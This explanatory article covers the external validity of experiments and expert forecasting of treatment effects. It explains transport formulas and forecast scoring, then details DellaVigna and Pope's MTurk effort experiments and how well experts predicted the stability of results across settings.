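# Expert forecasts of experimental effects in new settings

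## What it means to forecast an experiment in a new setting

Researchers, aid agencies and governments often have to judge whether an intervention that worked in one place will work in another, and they usually do so informally. Since about 2015, social scientists have been collecting some of these judgments as expert forecasts, which are predictions of a study's result by researchers or practitioners who have not seen it. Dedicated websites, chiefly the Social Science Prediction Platform, store the forecasts until the experiment is over, when anyone can compare them with the result.

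In one migration corridor in Bangladesh (a home district paired with the district where its migrants go to work), an experiment found that a programme that made it easier to adopt mobile banking led migrants to send more money home and reduced rural poverty. In *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024) start from that result and ask in which of several hundred other corridors in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan the programme deserves support. The corridors differ in distance, household income and the kind of people who migrate, and any of these could change the effect. Nobody can run a trial in every corridor, so a planner has to rely on predictions for nearly all of them. In the team's calculations, a planner who ran the next trial where the programme looked most promising, and then applied the result everywhere, could do worse than one who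 ran no further trial.

### Effects and what changes them

A treatment effect is the difference between an outcome with an intervention and the same outcome without it. Nobody can observe this difference for a single person, because each person either receives the intervention or does not. Experimenters therefore randomly assign people to a treated or an untreated group and compare the groups' average outcomes. An effect size is a treatment effect on a common scale, usually in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome, which measure how widely the outcome varies from person to person. If a reading programme adds 5 points to scores on a test with an SD of 20, its effect size is 0.25 SD. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) cite an average effect size of 0.12 SD across 635 results from development programmes.

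External validity is the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in others. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, distinguish it from internal validity, which is whether a study got the effect right for the population it sampled. The target setting is the population, place, time and conditions for which someone wants a prediction. Degtiar and Rose list four ways it can differ from the study: the people, the surroundings, the treatment (such as its dose or the training of staff), and how researchers measure the outcome. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2018), in *From Local to Global*, measure external validity by the size of the error in predicting the effect in a new population. This measure can be applied to expert forecasts as well as statistical models.

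An effect modifier is a feature of people or circumstances that changes the size of a treatment effect. Whether a feature counts as one depends on how the researcher expresses the effect. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, illustrate this with older data on blood-pressure drugs and strokes. Without treatment, 15 in 1,000 people at mild risk would have a stroke within five years, compared with 200 in 1,000 at moderate risk. The drugs multiply the risk by 0.6 in both groups, so risk level does not modify the effect when it is expressed as a ratio. It does modify the absolute effect, because the drugs avert 6 strokes per 1,000 people in the mild group and 80 in the moderate group. A forecaster who applies the moderate group's ratio to the mild group predicts the effect correctly, but one who applies the absolute difference predicts 80 averted strokes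 per 1,000 people, which is impossible because only 15 would occur without treatment.

### The transport formula

Transportability is the formal theory of when, and by what formula, a researcher can compute the effect for one setting from an effect measured in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, introduce it with a trial in Los Angeles whose findings someone wants to apply to New York City, where the population is older. Suppose the trial measured the results separately in every age group. The natural step is to keep the age-specific results and to replace the age mix of Los Angeles with that of New York:

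$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

Here y is the outcome, x the treatment and z the age group. The expression do(x) means that the experimenter set the treatment rather than letting people choose it. P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P* for probabilities in New York. The formula gives the distribution of outcomes in New York under treatment x by taking the distribution seen in Los Angeles in each age group and weighting it by the share of New Yorkers in that group. The treatment effect for New York is the difference between the average outcome with the treatment and the average without it, each calculated this way.

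For the formula to hold, the variables in z must describe people as they were before treatment and cover everything that makes outcomes under treatment differ between the two cities. Once the experimenter has set the treatment and recorded z, knowing a person's city should not improve the prediction of their outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables with this property S-admissible, where S is their symbol for whatever distinguishes the two populations.

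According to Degtiar and Rose, the condition requires in practice that researchers have measured all effect modifiers that differ between the study and the target, that every kind of person in the target had some chance of entering the study, and that the treatment is the same in both places. Cancer trials often fall short on the second requirement because they underrepresent African Americans. A trial that enrolled no African Americans has no result for that group to reweight, however good the census data for the target may be. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (2020) explains that reweighting also fails when a modifier is measured in the trial but not in the target, because P*(z) is then missing.

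Suppose a treatment raises a score by 10 points in group A and by 2 points in group B, and 80% of a laboratory sample belongs to group A and the rest to group B. The average effect in the laboratory is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points. In a target setting where only 30% of people belong to group A, the average effect is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points. The average effect is almost halved because the mix of people is different, even though each group responds the same way in both settings.

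Suppose an expert who has read about the 8.4 points forecasts "about 4" in the target. Her forecast implies beliefs about the groups, even though she has not mentioned them. If she thinks that both group effects carry over, she must believe that a quarter of the target belongs to group A, because 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. If she knows that the share is 30%, she must think that at least one group responds a little less there, for example that group A gains 8.7 points instead of 10. She could also believe that half of the target belongs to group A and that every effect shrinks by a third, which again gives 4. In each case her forecast is close to the true value of 4.4, but in the last case this is because she has made two errors that mostly cancel, and they may not cancel in the next setting.

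### What reweighting cannot reach

Choosing z takes judgment. Pearl and Bareinboim change their example so that the trial recorded language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency is correlated with age but doesn't itself affect how people respond. If New Yorkers are as old as Angelenos but acquire their language skills earlier, the Los Angeles effect applies unchanged, and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the effect does need adjusting. The recorded data look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing why the cities differ. The formula also fails when the treatment itself changes z, as when z is a biomarker through which a drug affects a disease. The weights must then reflect how the drug changes the biomarker in the target population.

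Another difficulty is that a single trial can show how an effect varies with age, which differs among participants, but not with interest rates, laws or institutions when these take one value per site, as they usually do. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, use microcredit experiments in six countries to try to predict the effect on household revenues in a seventh, Bosnia and Herzegovina. Their analysis has nine setting-level terms, but six sites allow at most five independent comparisons. Enrolling more borrowers in each country would make each country's estimate more precise but would not add any comparisons.

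The simplest illustration from Boyarsky and colleagues has two features, which could be a high interest rate and heavy promotion. One trial had neither feature, another had both, and the effect was 1.2 larger in the second. If both features are twice as strong in the target setting, the predicted effect exceeds the first trial's effect by 2.4. If the target has only the high interest rate, the trials do not determine the prediction, because any division of the 1.2 between the two features fits them. Assuming that neither feature can shift the effect by more than 1, the interest rate must contribute between 0.2 and 1, and tighter assumptions narrow that range. Even this result depends on a model in which the features' contributions are linear and additive, and Boyarsky and colleagues do not examine what happens when that model is wrong. An expert who forecasts a single number for the high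 interest rate alone is adding an assumption of her own, whether or not she notices.

Dehejia and colleagues tested how much these setting-level features matter, using a natural experiment in which the treatment is the sexes of a family's first two children. Parents whose first two children are of the same sex are more likely to have a third, which affects whether the mother works. With census data going back to 1960, they repeated the analysis more than 100 times across many countries and years. Features of the country and year reduced the error of predictions for new contexts more than features of the individual mothers did, and the role of an individual characteristic such as age tended to depend on the country. They acknowledge that their design contributed to this result, because they had few individual characteristics to work with and some of the country-level variables, such as the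 rate of labour force participation, are close to being the outcome itself. Still, a forecaster who corrected only for the mix of people would have missed most of the predictable variation in their data.

### Structured speculation

Pearl and Bareinboim write that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private." Listing reasons why a result may not hold in a new setting makes a researcher look careful, while stating an assumption under which it would hold invites others to look for counterexamples.

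The economists Abhijit Banerjee, Sylvain Chassang and Erik Snowberg propose "structured speculation", in which experimenters openly write down their honest beliefs about what will work where. They accept that advice about other settings is subjective, but argue that it should still draw on what the experiment found. According to a World Bank blog post on the proposal, experimenters should label their speculation as such, be systematic, and be precise enough for later evidence to prove them wrong.

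In the example with groups A and B, a structured speculation could be that 25% to 35% of the target belongs to group A, and that the treatment will raise scores there by 9 to 11 points in group A and by 1 to 3 points in group B. The average effect would then lie between 3 and 5.8 points. If a trial in the target found an average effect of 1 point, a head count would show whether the share was wrong, and the results by group would show whether the effects were. An expert who had forecast only "about 4" would learn that her forecast was wrong, but not why.

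The proposal also influences the original experiment, because someone who will have to state for whom a treatment works has a reason to recruit enough people from both groups and record who belongs to which. Dehejia and colleagues give the same advice based on their own results, which depended on background data that a researcher interested only in internal validity would not need to collect. A written belief can still be inaccurate. Experimenters may also be too hopeful about their own treatment, which is one reason to ask outsiders as well.

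### Three tasks that look alike

People speak of "predicting experiments" as if it were one skill. It covers at least three tasks, and they draw on different knowledge.

In an exact replication, researchers repeat the same treatment with new participants from the same kind of population. Nothing relevant about the setting is supposed to change, so the forecaster mostly judges whether the original finding was sound. The forecaster can doubt it for reasons unrelated to the replication's setting, such as a small sample, a barely significant result, or a journal's preference for publishing surprising findings.

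Forecasting a new treatment in a known setting is a different problem. An example is predicting whether waiving transfer fees in the Bangladeshi corridor would increase remittances more than a text-message reminder. The forecaster may know the population and its usual behaviour in detail, and perhaps the effects of other programmes there, but has no measurement of the new treatment's effect. The transport formula does not help, because there is no P(y|do(x), z) to carry over.

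When a known treatment is tried in a new setting, such as the same banking programme in a Pakistani corridor, the forecaster has a measured effect and must judge how the population differs, which differences modify the effect, and whether the programme will be delivered in the same form. The transport formula exists for this task, which is the one policymakers face most often. In practice it overlaps with the other tasks, because an agency that takes a programme to another country will usually change its content, giving the forecaster a partly new treatment as well as a new setting.

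Success at one forecasting task is weak evidence of skill at another. DellaVigna and colleagues mention two earlier cases in which forecasts correlated highly with outcomes. In one, forecasters estimated the probability that laboratory experiments in economics would replicate. In the other, forecasters predicted which of several new treatments would motivate people most. Neither case involved moving a known treatment to a different setting, and experts have since misjudged how stable results are when only the setting changes.

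### How to score a forecast

A forecast needs a fixed form before it can be scored. In a pilot for their platform, DellaVigna and colleagues chose three field experiments that a journal had accepted on the basis of their design, before any results existed. Respondents read a short account of the setting, design and outcomes, saw the average and standard deviation (SD) of each outcome in a reference group, and then gave the effect they expected. The pilot gathered 772 predictions from 106 people. Collecting predictions in advance guards against hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after the event that one knew the result all along. It also helps show whether a finding of no effect is surprising. For example, respondents expected home visits by community workers in Mozambique to raise HIV testing by 0.23 SD, so an effect of zero would be surprising.

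The design of the questionnaire can change people's forecasts. Respondents who used a slider running from −1 to +1 SD predicted an average effect of 0.21 SD, while those whose slider ran from −0.5 to +0.5 SD predicted 0.12 SD. Only one person in the second group chose the upper limit, so the narrower range hardly restricted their answers directly. Most other details of the form made no difference, including whether people answered in SD or in raw units such as the percentage of households tested.

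Researchers must then match the forecasts with the results, which can take a lot of work. For *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), the team converted forecasts to a common SD scale and checked whether each result answered the question that the forecaster had received. That check removed 1,549 of 3,068 forecasting targets. An apparent forecasting error can easily arise because the outcome, sample or time period changed between the plan and the final paper.

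Suppose that an expert has forecast the effects of three treatments, in points on some scale, and that the results are in.

| Treatment | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Reminders | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Leaflets | 2 | −1 | 3 |

The expert did badly when judged by the size of the errors. The mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and result, is (6 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 4 points. The root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight by squaring them before averaging, is about 4.2. All three forecasts were too high, so the bias, the average forecast minus the average result, is also 4 points (6 − 2). Predicting no effect for every treatment would have given a mean absolute error of only 2.7 points.

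The expert predicted the correct sign for coaching and reminders but not for leaflets, which did slight harm where she expected a benefit. She ranked all three treatments correctly, with coaching first, reminders second and leaflets last. Rank-order accuracy measures how well forecasts order the treatments, regardless of errors in the predicted effect sizes. It can be expressed as a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for a fully reversed order to 1 for a perfect one, and hers is 1. A random guess would order three treatments correctly one time in six, however, so her perfect score is weak evidence of skill.

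The ordinary correlation between her forecasts and the results is 0.94. It measures how closely the points follow a straight line, regardless of where that line lies or how steep it is. Halving every forecast, to 5, 3 and 1, leaves the correlation at 0.94 but reduces the mean absolute error from 4 points to 1. This is a simple case of shrinkage, which means pulling forecasts towards a typical value to correct for habitual overestimation. Because the correlation is unaffected by this kind of scaling, a group of experts can show a high correlation with the results and still exaggerate nearly every one of them.

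Which measure matters depends on the decision. If a ministry will fund one of the three treatments regardless, it needs only their order, and this expert would have led it to the best choice. But if it can justify coaching only for a gain of at least 5 points, her forecast of 10 would have led it to waste money.

A trial's result is an estimate with sampling error, which adds to the expected error of any forecast compared with it. If a treatment's true effect is τ and the trial's standard error is σ, a forecast f has an expected squared error of (f − τ)² + σ² against the result. When σ is 2 points, even a forecaster who knew the true effect exactly would typically miss the published figure by about 2 points. The measured error also depends on whether a study scores individual forecasts or the group's average. If one person forecasts 1, another forecasts 7 and the result is 4, each misses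 by 3 points but their average is exactly right.

Forecasters sometimes give a probability instead of a size, such as the chance that a finding will replicate or that an effect will be positive. The usual score for these forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the expert had given probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 that coaching, reminders and leaflets would have positive effects, her score would be (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.18, because the leaflets did not have one. Answering 0.5 every time gives 0.25 whatever the outcomes. She would have scored 0.33 if she had been certain that all three effects would be positive.

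Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns 70%, about 70% happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, and good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If half of a set of studies replicate, a person who answers 50% for each one is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the sound studies from the doubtful ones. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25, and anyone who gave the sound studies suitably higher probabilities would score lower.

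## One task, many changes of setting: the button-pressing experiments

To test whether experts can predict how a change of setting affects a result, researchers need an experiment they can repeat while changing one thing at a time. The economists DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, built one around a tedious ten-minute keyboard task. In 2015 they used it to test how well academics could forecast the results of new treatments in a known setting, and the *Journal of Political Economy* published that work in 2018. In a second round, also in 2018, they changed the workers, the task and the terms, and asked academics how much the results would change.

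### Pressing two keys for ten minutes

In May 2015 DellaVigna and Pope recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each worker received $1 for alternately pressing the "a" and "b" keys as quickly as possible for ten minutes, and scored a point for every pair. The task is pointless but tiring, so the score measures how hard someone is willing to try. DellaVigna and Pope randomly assigned the 9,861 workers to 18 treatments, with about 550 workers in each. The treatments differed only in one paragraph of the instructions, a one-line reminder, and the running total of earnings on the screen.

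Four treatments varied ordinary pay: no bonus, or a bonus of 1, 4 or 10 cents per 100 points. Most of the others came from research in behavioural economics and psychology. Some workers earned money for the Red Cross instead of themselves, some had to wait two or four weeks for their bonus, and some had a 1% chance of $1 per 100 points in place of a sure cent. Others received an unconditional gift of 40 cents, were told that many participants had scored more than 2,000 points, or were asked to try as hard as they could.

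Without a bonus, workers averaged 1,521 points. A bonus of 1 cent per 100 points raised the average to 2,029, and 10 cents per 100 points raised it to 2,175. Workers who received the gift averaged only 1,602, and none of the psychological appeals raised the average as much as the 1-cent bonus did.

Before looking at the full results, DellaVigna and Pope wrote to 314 researchers, mainly in behavioural economics, psychology and experimental economics, and 208 returned a complete set of forecasts. These experts read a description of the task and could try it. They saw the average scores for no bonus, the 1-cent bonus and the 10-cent bonus, then used a slider from 1,000 to 2,500 points to forecast the average score for each of the other 15 treatments. Five randomly chosen respondents could receive up to $1,000 each, minus an amount that grew with their squared errors.

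### How close the forecasts came

The average of the 208 forecasts was off by about 93 points per treatment, or 5% of a typical score, and had a correlation of 0.77 with the results. It correctly ranked all six treatments without performance pay. Its largest error was for a token bonus of 1 cent per 1,000 points, where the experts expected 1,657 points and the workers scored 1,883.

Individual experts did much worse. They missed by 169 points on average, and 96% of them were less accurate than the group's average forecast. The experts had seen three results, and a forecaster who entered the mean of those three, 1,908 points, for every treatment would have missed by 129 points. So the typical expert, drawing on knowledge of the research on motivation, made larger errors than someone who ignored the differences between treatments.

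DellaVigna and Pope also collected forecasts from students and from MTurk workers who had not taken part in the experiment.

| Forecasters | Error of a typical individual (points) | Error of the group's average forecast (points) | Rank correlation, typical individual | Rank correlation, group's average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics (208) | 169 | 93 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| PhD students (147) | 168 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
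| Undergraduates (158) | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| MBA students (160) | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| MTurk workers (762) | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

Academics and PhD students were the most accurate individuals at predicting the size of the results, and MTurk workers were far behind. But a typical MTurk worker ranked the 15 treatments as well as a typical academic did, and the workers' average forecast ranked them almost perfectly. The workers' main mistake was forecasting too low overall. A quarter of them gave forecasts that were, on average, at least 200 points below the results, possibly because the sliders started near the left-hand end. Forecasting every treatment too low makes the predicted sizes less accurate but doesn't change the ranking. A firm could therefore have polled the workers to pick the best treatment, but it would have needed the academics or students to predict how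 many more points a treatment would bring.

### Why averaging helps, and what it leaves

The gain from averaging follows from the algebra of squared error. Take one treatment with result y. Let f_i be the forecast of expert i and f̄ the average forecast of the whole pool. Each expert's error splits into two parts, f_i − y = (f_i − f̄) + (f̄ − y). The first part is the expert's distance from the group, and the second is the group's distance from the truth. When we square this and average over experts, the cross term disappears, because distances from an average sum to zero:

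$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - y)^2 = (\bar f - y)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2$$

The left side is the typical individual's squared error. The first term on the right is the squared bias that the group shares, and the last term, V, measures how much the experts disagree. If we draw N experts at random from the pool and average their forecasts, the group's bias stays as it was, while the disagreement shrinks in proportion to N:

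$$E\left[(\bar f_N - y)^2\right] = (\bar f - y)^2 + \frac{V}{N}$$

Across the 15 treatments, the squared error averaged 49,822 for individual academics and 12,606 for their average forecast. The difference, 37,216, is V. For groups of five the formula gives 12,606 + 37,216/5 = 20,049, and for groups of 20 it gives 14,467. When DellaVigna and Pope drew such groups from their data, they got 20,081 and 14,430. The root mean squared error falls from 223 points for one expert to 142 for five, 120 for 20 and 112 for the whole pool, so most of the improvement comes from the first five experts.

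Adding more experts from the same pool could never bring the error below 112 points, or 12,606 when squared. Sampling error in the experiment explains only about 750 of that 12,606. The rest comes from mistakes the experts shared, mostly on a few treatments. The token bonus alone accounts for more than a quarter, and three treatments that offered a lump sum of 40 or 80 cents for reaching 2,000 points account for nearly half. The experts' average forecast was 150 to 180 points too low for each of those three.

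DellaVigna and Pope modeled the forecasts with three sources of error: a mistake all forecasters share about a treatment, a personal tendency to forecast high or low, and random noise. Averaging removes the noise, but it removes the personal tendencies only if they balance out. Far more of the MTurk workers tended to forecast low than high, so the average forecast of 762 workers was still off by 147 points, though its ranking of the treatments was nearly perfect.

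On average across treatments, 37% of the academics came closer to the result than the group's average forecast did, but they were different people from one treatment to the next.

### Who forecast well

Averaging forecasts would be less necessary if the best experts could be identified beforehand, but seniority did not identify them. Full professors missed by about 16 points more than assistant professors, and associate professors by about 24 points more, although these gaps shrank and became statistically uncertain after the analysis controlled for citations and field. Highly cited researchers were no more accurate than others. Accuracy was also about the same for economists and psychologists, and for experts who had and had not used MTurk in their own research.

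The most direct test of specialist knowledge compared each expert's forecasts for treatments they had published on with their forecasts for other treatments. Forecasts were about 7 points worse for treatments the expert had published on, a difference well within chance, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 9 points. The experts had not expected this. When asked to guess how accurate various groups would be, they wrongly predicted that the 15 most cited among them would do better than the rest and that PhD students would do worse.

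A short track record was more useful. Forecasting one of the 15 treatments, the 4-cent bonus, required no psychology, since a careful person could estimate its result from the 1-cent and 10-cent results on the screen. People who forecast it well also tended to forecast the other treatments well, and the link was strongest among MTurk workers. DellaVigna and Pope predicted accuracy from how well each person forecast the 4-cent bonus, how long the person spent on the survey and how confident the person reported being. They always tested the predictions on people left out of the estimation. They called the top fifth by predicted accuracy "superforecasters", a term from research on geopolitical forecasting.

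Individually, the top fifth of students missed by 148 points on the remaining treatments, compared with 175 for the academics. Averages of 20 top students missed by 76 points, compared with 101 for averages of 20 academics. The top fifth of MTurk workers did slightly worse than the academics individually, missing by 189 points, but averages of 20 of these workers did better, missing by 82. Selecting the top fifth of academics barely improved accuracy, perhaps because few academics were careless.

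This skill may not carry over from one experiment to another. Thirty-five people made forecasts for both the 2015 and 2018 experiments, and those who were more accurate in 2015 were not more accurate in 2018. DellaVigna and Pope suspect that finding people who forecast well in general takes more forecasters and more experiments than they had.

### Six changes of setting

In 2015 the experts forecast the results of new treatments in a single setting. *Stability of Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope 2019, published in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2022) examined whether results carry over to other settings. In May 2018 DellaVigna and Pope recruited 9,811 new MTurk workers, again for $1 each, and randomly assigned them to four versions of the experiment. Each version had 15 of the original treatments, leaving out the three lump-sum ones, with about 150 workers per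 treatment.

The first version repeated the key-pressing job. In the second, workers typed the occupations from as many American World War II draft cards as they could in ten minutes, a job useful to historians. In the third, workers had to type 40 cards, and only then learned that they could do up to 20 more. Their treatment applied to those extra cards, so the outcome was willingness to continue, not speed. The fourth version was the third without a consent form, so workers had no reason to think they were in an experiment. Because people type far fewer cards than key pairs, DellaVigna and Pope multiplied the pay per unit by 50. For example, the bonus of 10 cents per 100 points became 5 cents per card.

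These versions, together with the 2015 data, allowed comparisons along six dimensions:

- pure replication, comparing 2015 with 2018;
- demographics, comparing men with women, graduates with non-graduates, and people up to 30 with older people;
- geography and culture, comparing workers in the United States with workers in India;
- the task, comparing key pressing with ten minutes of card typing;
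- the measure of output, comparing speed with extra work, and also the first five minutes of key pressing with the last five;
- the consent form, comparing the extra-work job with and without it.

Scores in points and scores in cards have no common unit, so DellaVigna and Pope compared the order of the treatments. For each pair of designs they ranked the 15 treatments by average effort in each design and calculated the rank correlation. With 15 treatments the formula is

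$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{15\,(15^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{560}$$

where d is the number of places a treatment moves between the two rankings. A correlation of 0.96 means that a treatment typically moves by a little over one place. At 0.73 it typically moves by about three places, and at 0.27 by about five. If the two rankings had nothing to do with each other, the typical move would be about six.

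### What full stability would look like

Even if every treatment worked the same way in both designs, the correlation would be below 1, because sampling error would change the order of treatments with similar effects. DellaVigna and Pope therefore calculated the correlation to expect under full stability, meaning that the design change doesn't affect how the treatments work and the order differs only by chance.

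For the pure replication they used a bootstrap, which simulates new samples by drawing repeatedly from an existing one. They drew 150 workers at random, with replacement, from each of the 15 treatments in the 2015 data, to match the size of the 2018 groups. They then ranked the treatments by their averages in the simulated sample and correlated this ranking with the actual one from 2015. The mean correlation over 1,000 repetitions was 0.94, which is about what an exact repeat should produce if nothing else had changed. For the demographic comparisons they split the workers at random, in the same proportions as the real groups, and measured how well the two random groups agreed.

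Drawing from key-pressing data cannot show what the order would be for card typing, so there they needed a model. In it, a worker goes on until the reward for one more unit no longer covers the cost of the extra effort, which gives

$$e = \frac{1}{\gamma}\left[\ln(s+p) - k\right]$$

Here e is effort, p is the pay per unit, s is the motivation a person has without pay, and γ and k describe how burdensome effort is. When γ is large, even a big rise in pay barely changes effort. The model represents each behavioural treatment as a change in s or p. For example, a cent paid two weeks later counts as some fraction of a cent today, and a cent given to the Red Cross counts as another fraction.

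The benchmark treats those fractions as features of people that should hold in any job, and s, γ, k and the scatter between workers as specific to each job. DellaVigna and Pope estimated both sets of numbers for both jobs. They simulated key pressers from the key-pressing estimates, then card typists with the same behavioural fractions but the costs and scatter of card typing, and correlated the rankings of the motivators in the two groups. The correlation averaged 0.50 over 1,000 runs. On these estimates, the motivators would rank only loosely alike in two jobs even if people responded to each motivator in the same way.

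DellaVigna and Pope tested the model on a treatment they had left out of the estimates, a 1-cent bonus combined with a plea to try hard. For key pressing, the model predicted 1,979 points and the result was 2,056. It did worse on extra cards, predicting 12.9 when workers typed 10.8.

### Forecasts against results

The forecasters this time were 55 of the 70 academics the researchers contacted. Fifty were behavioural economists and five were specialists in replication. They saw the 2015 results and four worked examples of rank correlations, then predicted the correlation for each of ten comparisons. For the replication, the three demographic splits and the comparison with India, they also saw the full-stability benchmark. Each expert forecast in the table below is the average over the 55 academics.

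| Comparison | Full-stability benchmark | Experts' forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key pressing, 2015 and 2018 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Men and women | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Graduates and non-graduates | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Up to 30 and over 30 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| United States and India | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Key pressing and ten-minute cards | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Ten-minute cards and extra cards | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
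| Key pressing and extra cards | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| First and last five minutes of key pressing | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Extra cards, with and without consent form | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The 2018 replication matched the original results nearly as closely as sampling noise allows, although its workers were slightly older and included more women and graduates. The experts had expected a somewhat weaker match. Their forecasts about demographics were much less accurate. They had just seen that the results from two random halves of the workers would have a correlation of 0.95, but they forecast about 0.73 for each demographic split, as if the treatments would rank quite differently by gender or education. The actual correlations were above 0.95 for all three splits, and only 5% of the experts had expected a correlation above 0.9.

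Results did differ in India, where the observed correlation of 0.65 was almost exactly what the experts forecast and fell short of the 0.89 benchmark (p = 0.049). Only 1,225 of the workers were in India, so their treatment averages are imprecise, but the benchmark already allows for the small sample. In the extra-card job, the correlation between the two countries was 0.72 against a benchmark of 0.76, so there is no sign of a real difference there. DellaVigna and Pope also compared states that voted Republican in 2016 with states that voted Democratic, a comparison they had not asked the experts about, and found a correlation of 0.96.

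Changing the job lowered the correlation to 0.59, in line with the experts' forecast of 0.66 and the benchmark's 0.50. The lowest of the ten correlations, 0.27, was between ten minutes of card typing and extra cards, which differ only in how the researchers measured effort. The experts had forecast 0.61. For key pressing and extra cards, where both the job and the measure changed, they forecast a lower correlation, 0.53, but the result was 0.65. Dropping the consent form made little difference, roughly as the experts had forecast.

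The ten-minute card job barely measures motivation, so the experts were wrong to expect two changes of setting to disturb the results on output more than one. Pay hardly changed output in that job. Workers typed 54 cards without a bonus, 59 for 1 cent per two cards and 56 for 5 cents per card, and the standard error of each average was nearly 2 cards, so chance decided much of the order. In the extra-card job, the same bonuses produced a clear pattern of 8.6, 12.6 and 17.4 cards. The key-pressing and extra-card jobs both gave precise results, and the correlation between them was higher than any correlation with the ten-minute job, whatever else had changed.

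The demographic splits show the same thing. The correlation between men's and women's responses was 0.96 in key pressing but only 0.27 in the ten-minute card job, where the benchmark was 0.43. A researcher who had run only the card job might have concluded that men and women respond to different motivators.

Forecasters could not have known beforehand that the card job would be so noisy, so DellaVigna and Pope gave a random half of them the average effort and standard errors at three levels of pay in each card job. This information barely changed the forecasts. Academics and PhD students who had it predicted 0.60 for ten-minute cards against extra cards, and those without it predicted 0.63.

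### How much better was the benchmark?

Across the ten comparisons, the benchmark missed the observed correlation by 0.10 on average, and the experts' average forecast missed it by 0.17. DellaVigna and Pope conclude that the benchmark predicts stability very well and that the experts' forecasts are only weakly related to actual stability. Chicago Booth Review, a magazine from Pope's business school, went further, reporting that test results are generally trustworthy but experts' forecasts of them are not.

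The benchmark's whole advantage comes from four comparisons, three demographic splits and one between the two halves of the same ten minutes, where nothing of substance changed but the experts wrongly expected that it had. On the other six, the experts missed by 0.12 on average and the benchmark by 0.15. Across all ten, the experts' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.68 with the outcomes, compared with 0.83 for the benchmark. Ten comparisons, several of them from overlapping data, are too few to support a firm ranking of the two methods.

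The benchmark was also not a true forecast in every case. DellaVigna and Pope could compute it from the 2015 data alone for the pure replication, but for the new jobs they had to use the 2018 results to learn how workers respond to pay and how much their scores vary. A planner without such data would have to run a pilot first. The benchmark is still a useful starting point because it gives the result to expect if the change of setting has no effect. The experts would have done better to start there and move away from it only for a reason.

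Averaging the experts' forecasts helped much less than in 2015, when it nearly halved the error. The average forecast had an error of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for a typical expert. Forty-two per cent of the experts were more accurate than the average forecast, compared with 4% in 2015. The algebra above explains why. The experts disagreed less this time, and most of their error came from a shared belief, so there was little individual noise to cancel. The PhD students held the same belief, and their average error was 0.15. The experts were also somewhat overconfident, because they expected to come within 0.1 of the truth on four of the ten comparisons but did so on 3.4.

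DellaVigna and Pope suggest that publication habits created the shared belief. When researchers find that men and women respond differently, they publish the finding and colleagues remember it, but if they find no difference, they may not even mention it. Someone who learns from the literature would then overrate demographic differences and see few noisy experiments, which journals seldom publish. The study did not test this explanation. Alternatively, the experts may have had a poor feel for the scale, since few people know from experience how much a ranking changes when the rank correlation is 0.73.

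The experts' 2015 forecast for the lottery treatment, a 1% chance of $1, looks more accurate in light of the 2018 data. They forecast 1,967 points, and the workers scored 1,896. In the 2018 repeat the same treatment scored 1,975, and it rose three to six places in the ranking in all four new versions. Part of the apparent error in 2015 may therefore have been specific to that run. The result for the token bonus did not move towards the forecast in this way.

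### What rank order hides

Rank correlation was a sensible way to compare points with cards, but it doesn't measure the size of effects. In key pressing, the 10-cent bonus raised men's average from 1,451 to 2,280 points, a gain of 829, and women's from 1,520 to 2,076, a gain of 556. Sex is therefore an effect modifier, as defined in the previous section. Using women's gain to predict men's would give an estimate one third too small, even though the treatments rank in almost the same order for both groups. The gap between countries is wider, with the same bonus adding 726 points in the United States and 379 in India. An expert who expected the size of effects to differ between demographic groups would have been right, but the survey had no question about size.

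It can also hide one large reversal among many small agreements. The 40-cent gift did almost nothing in key pressing, ranking second from the bottom in 2015, but it ranked third from the top in the extra-card job. Workers with the gift typed 13.1 extra cards, more than those on the 1-cent piece rate, and 14.1 in the version without a consent form. When DellaVigna and Pope plotted the extra-card results against the model's predictions under full stability, all 15 treatments lined up except the gift and the lottery.

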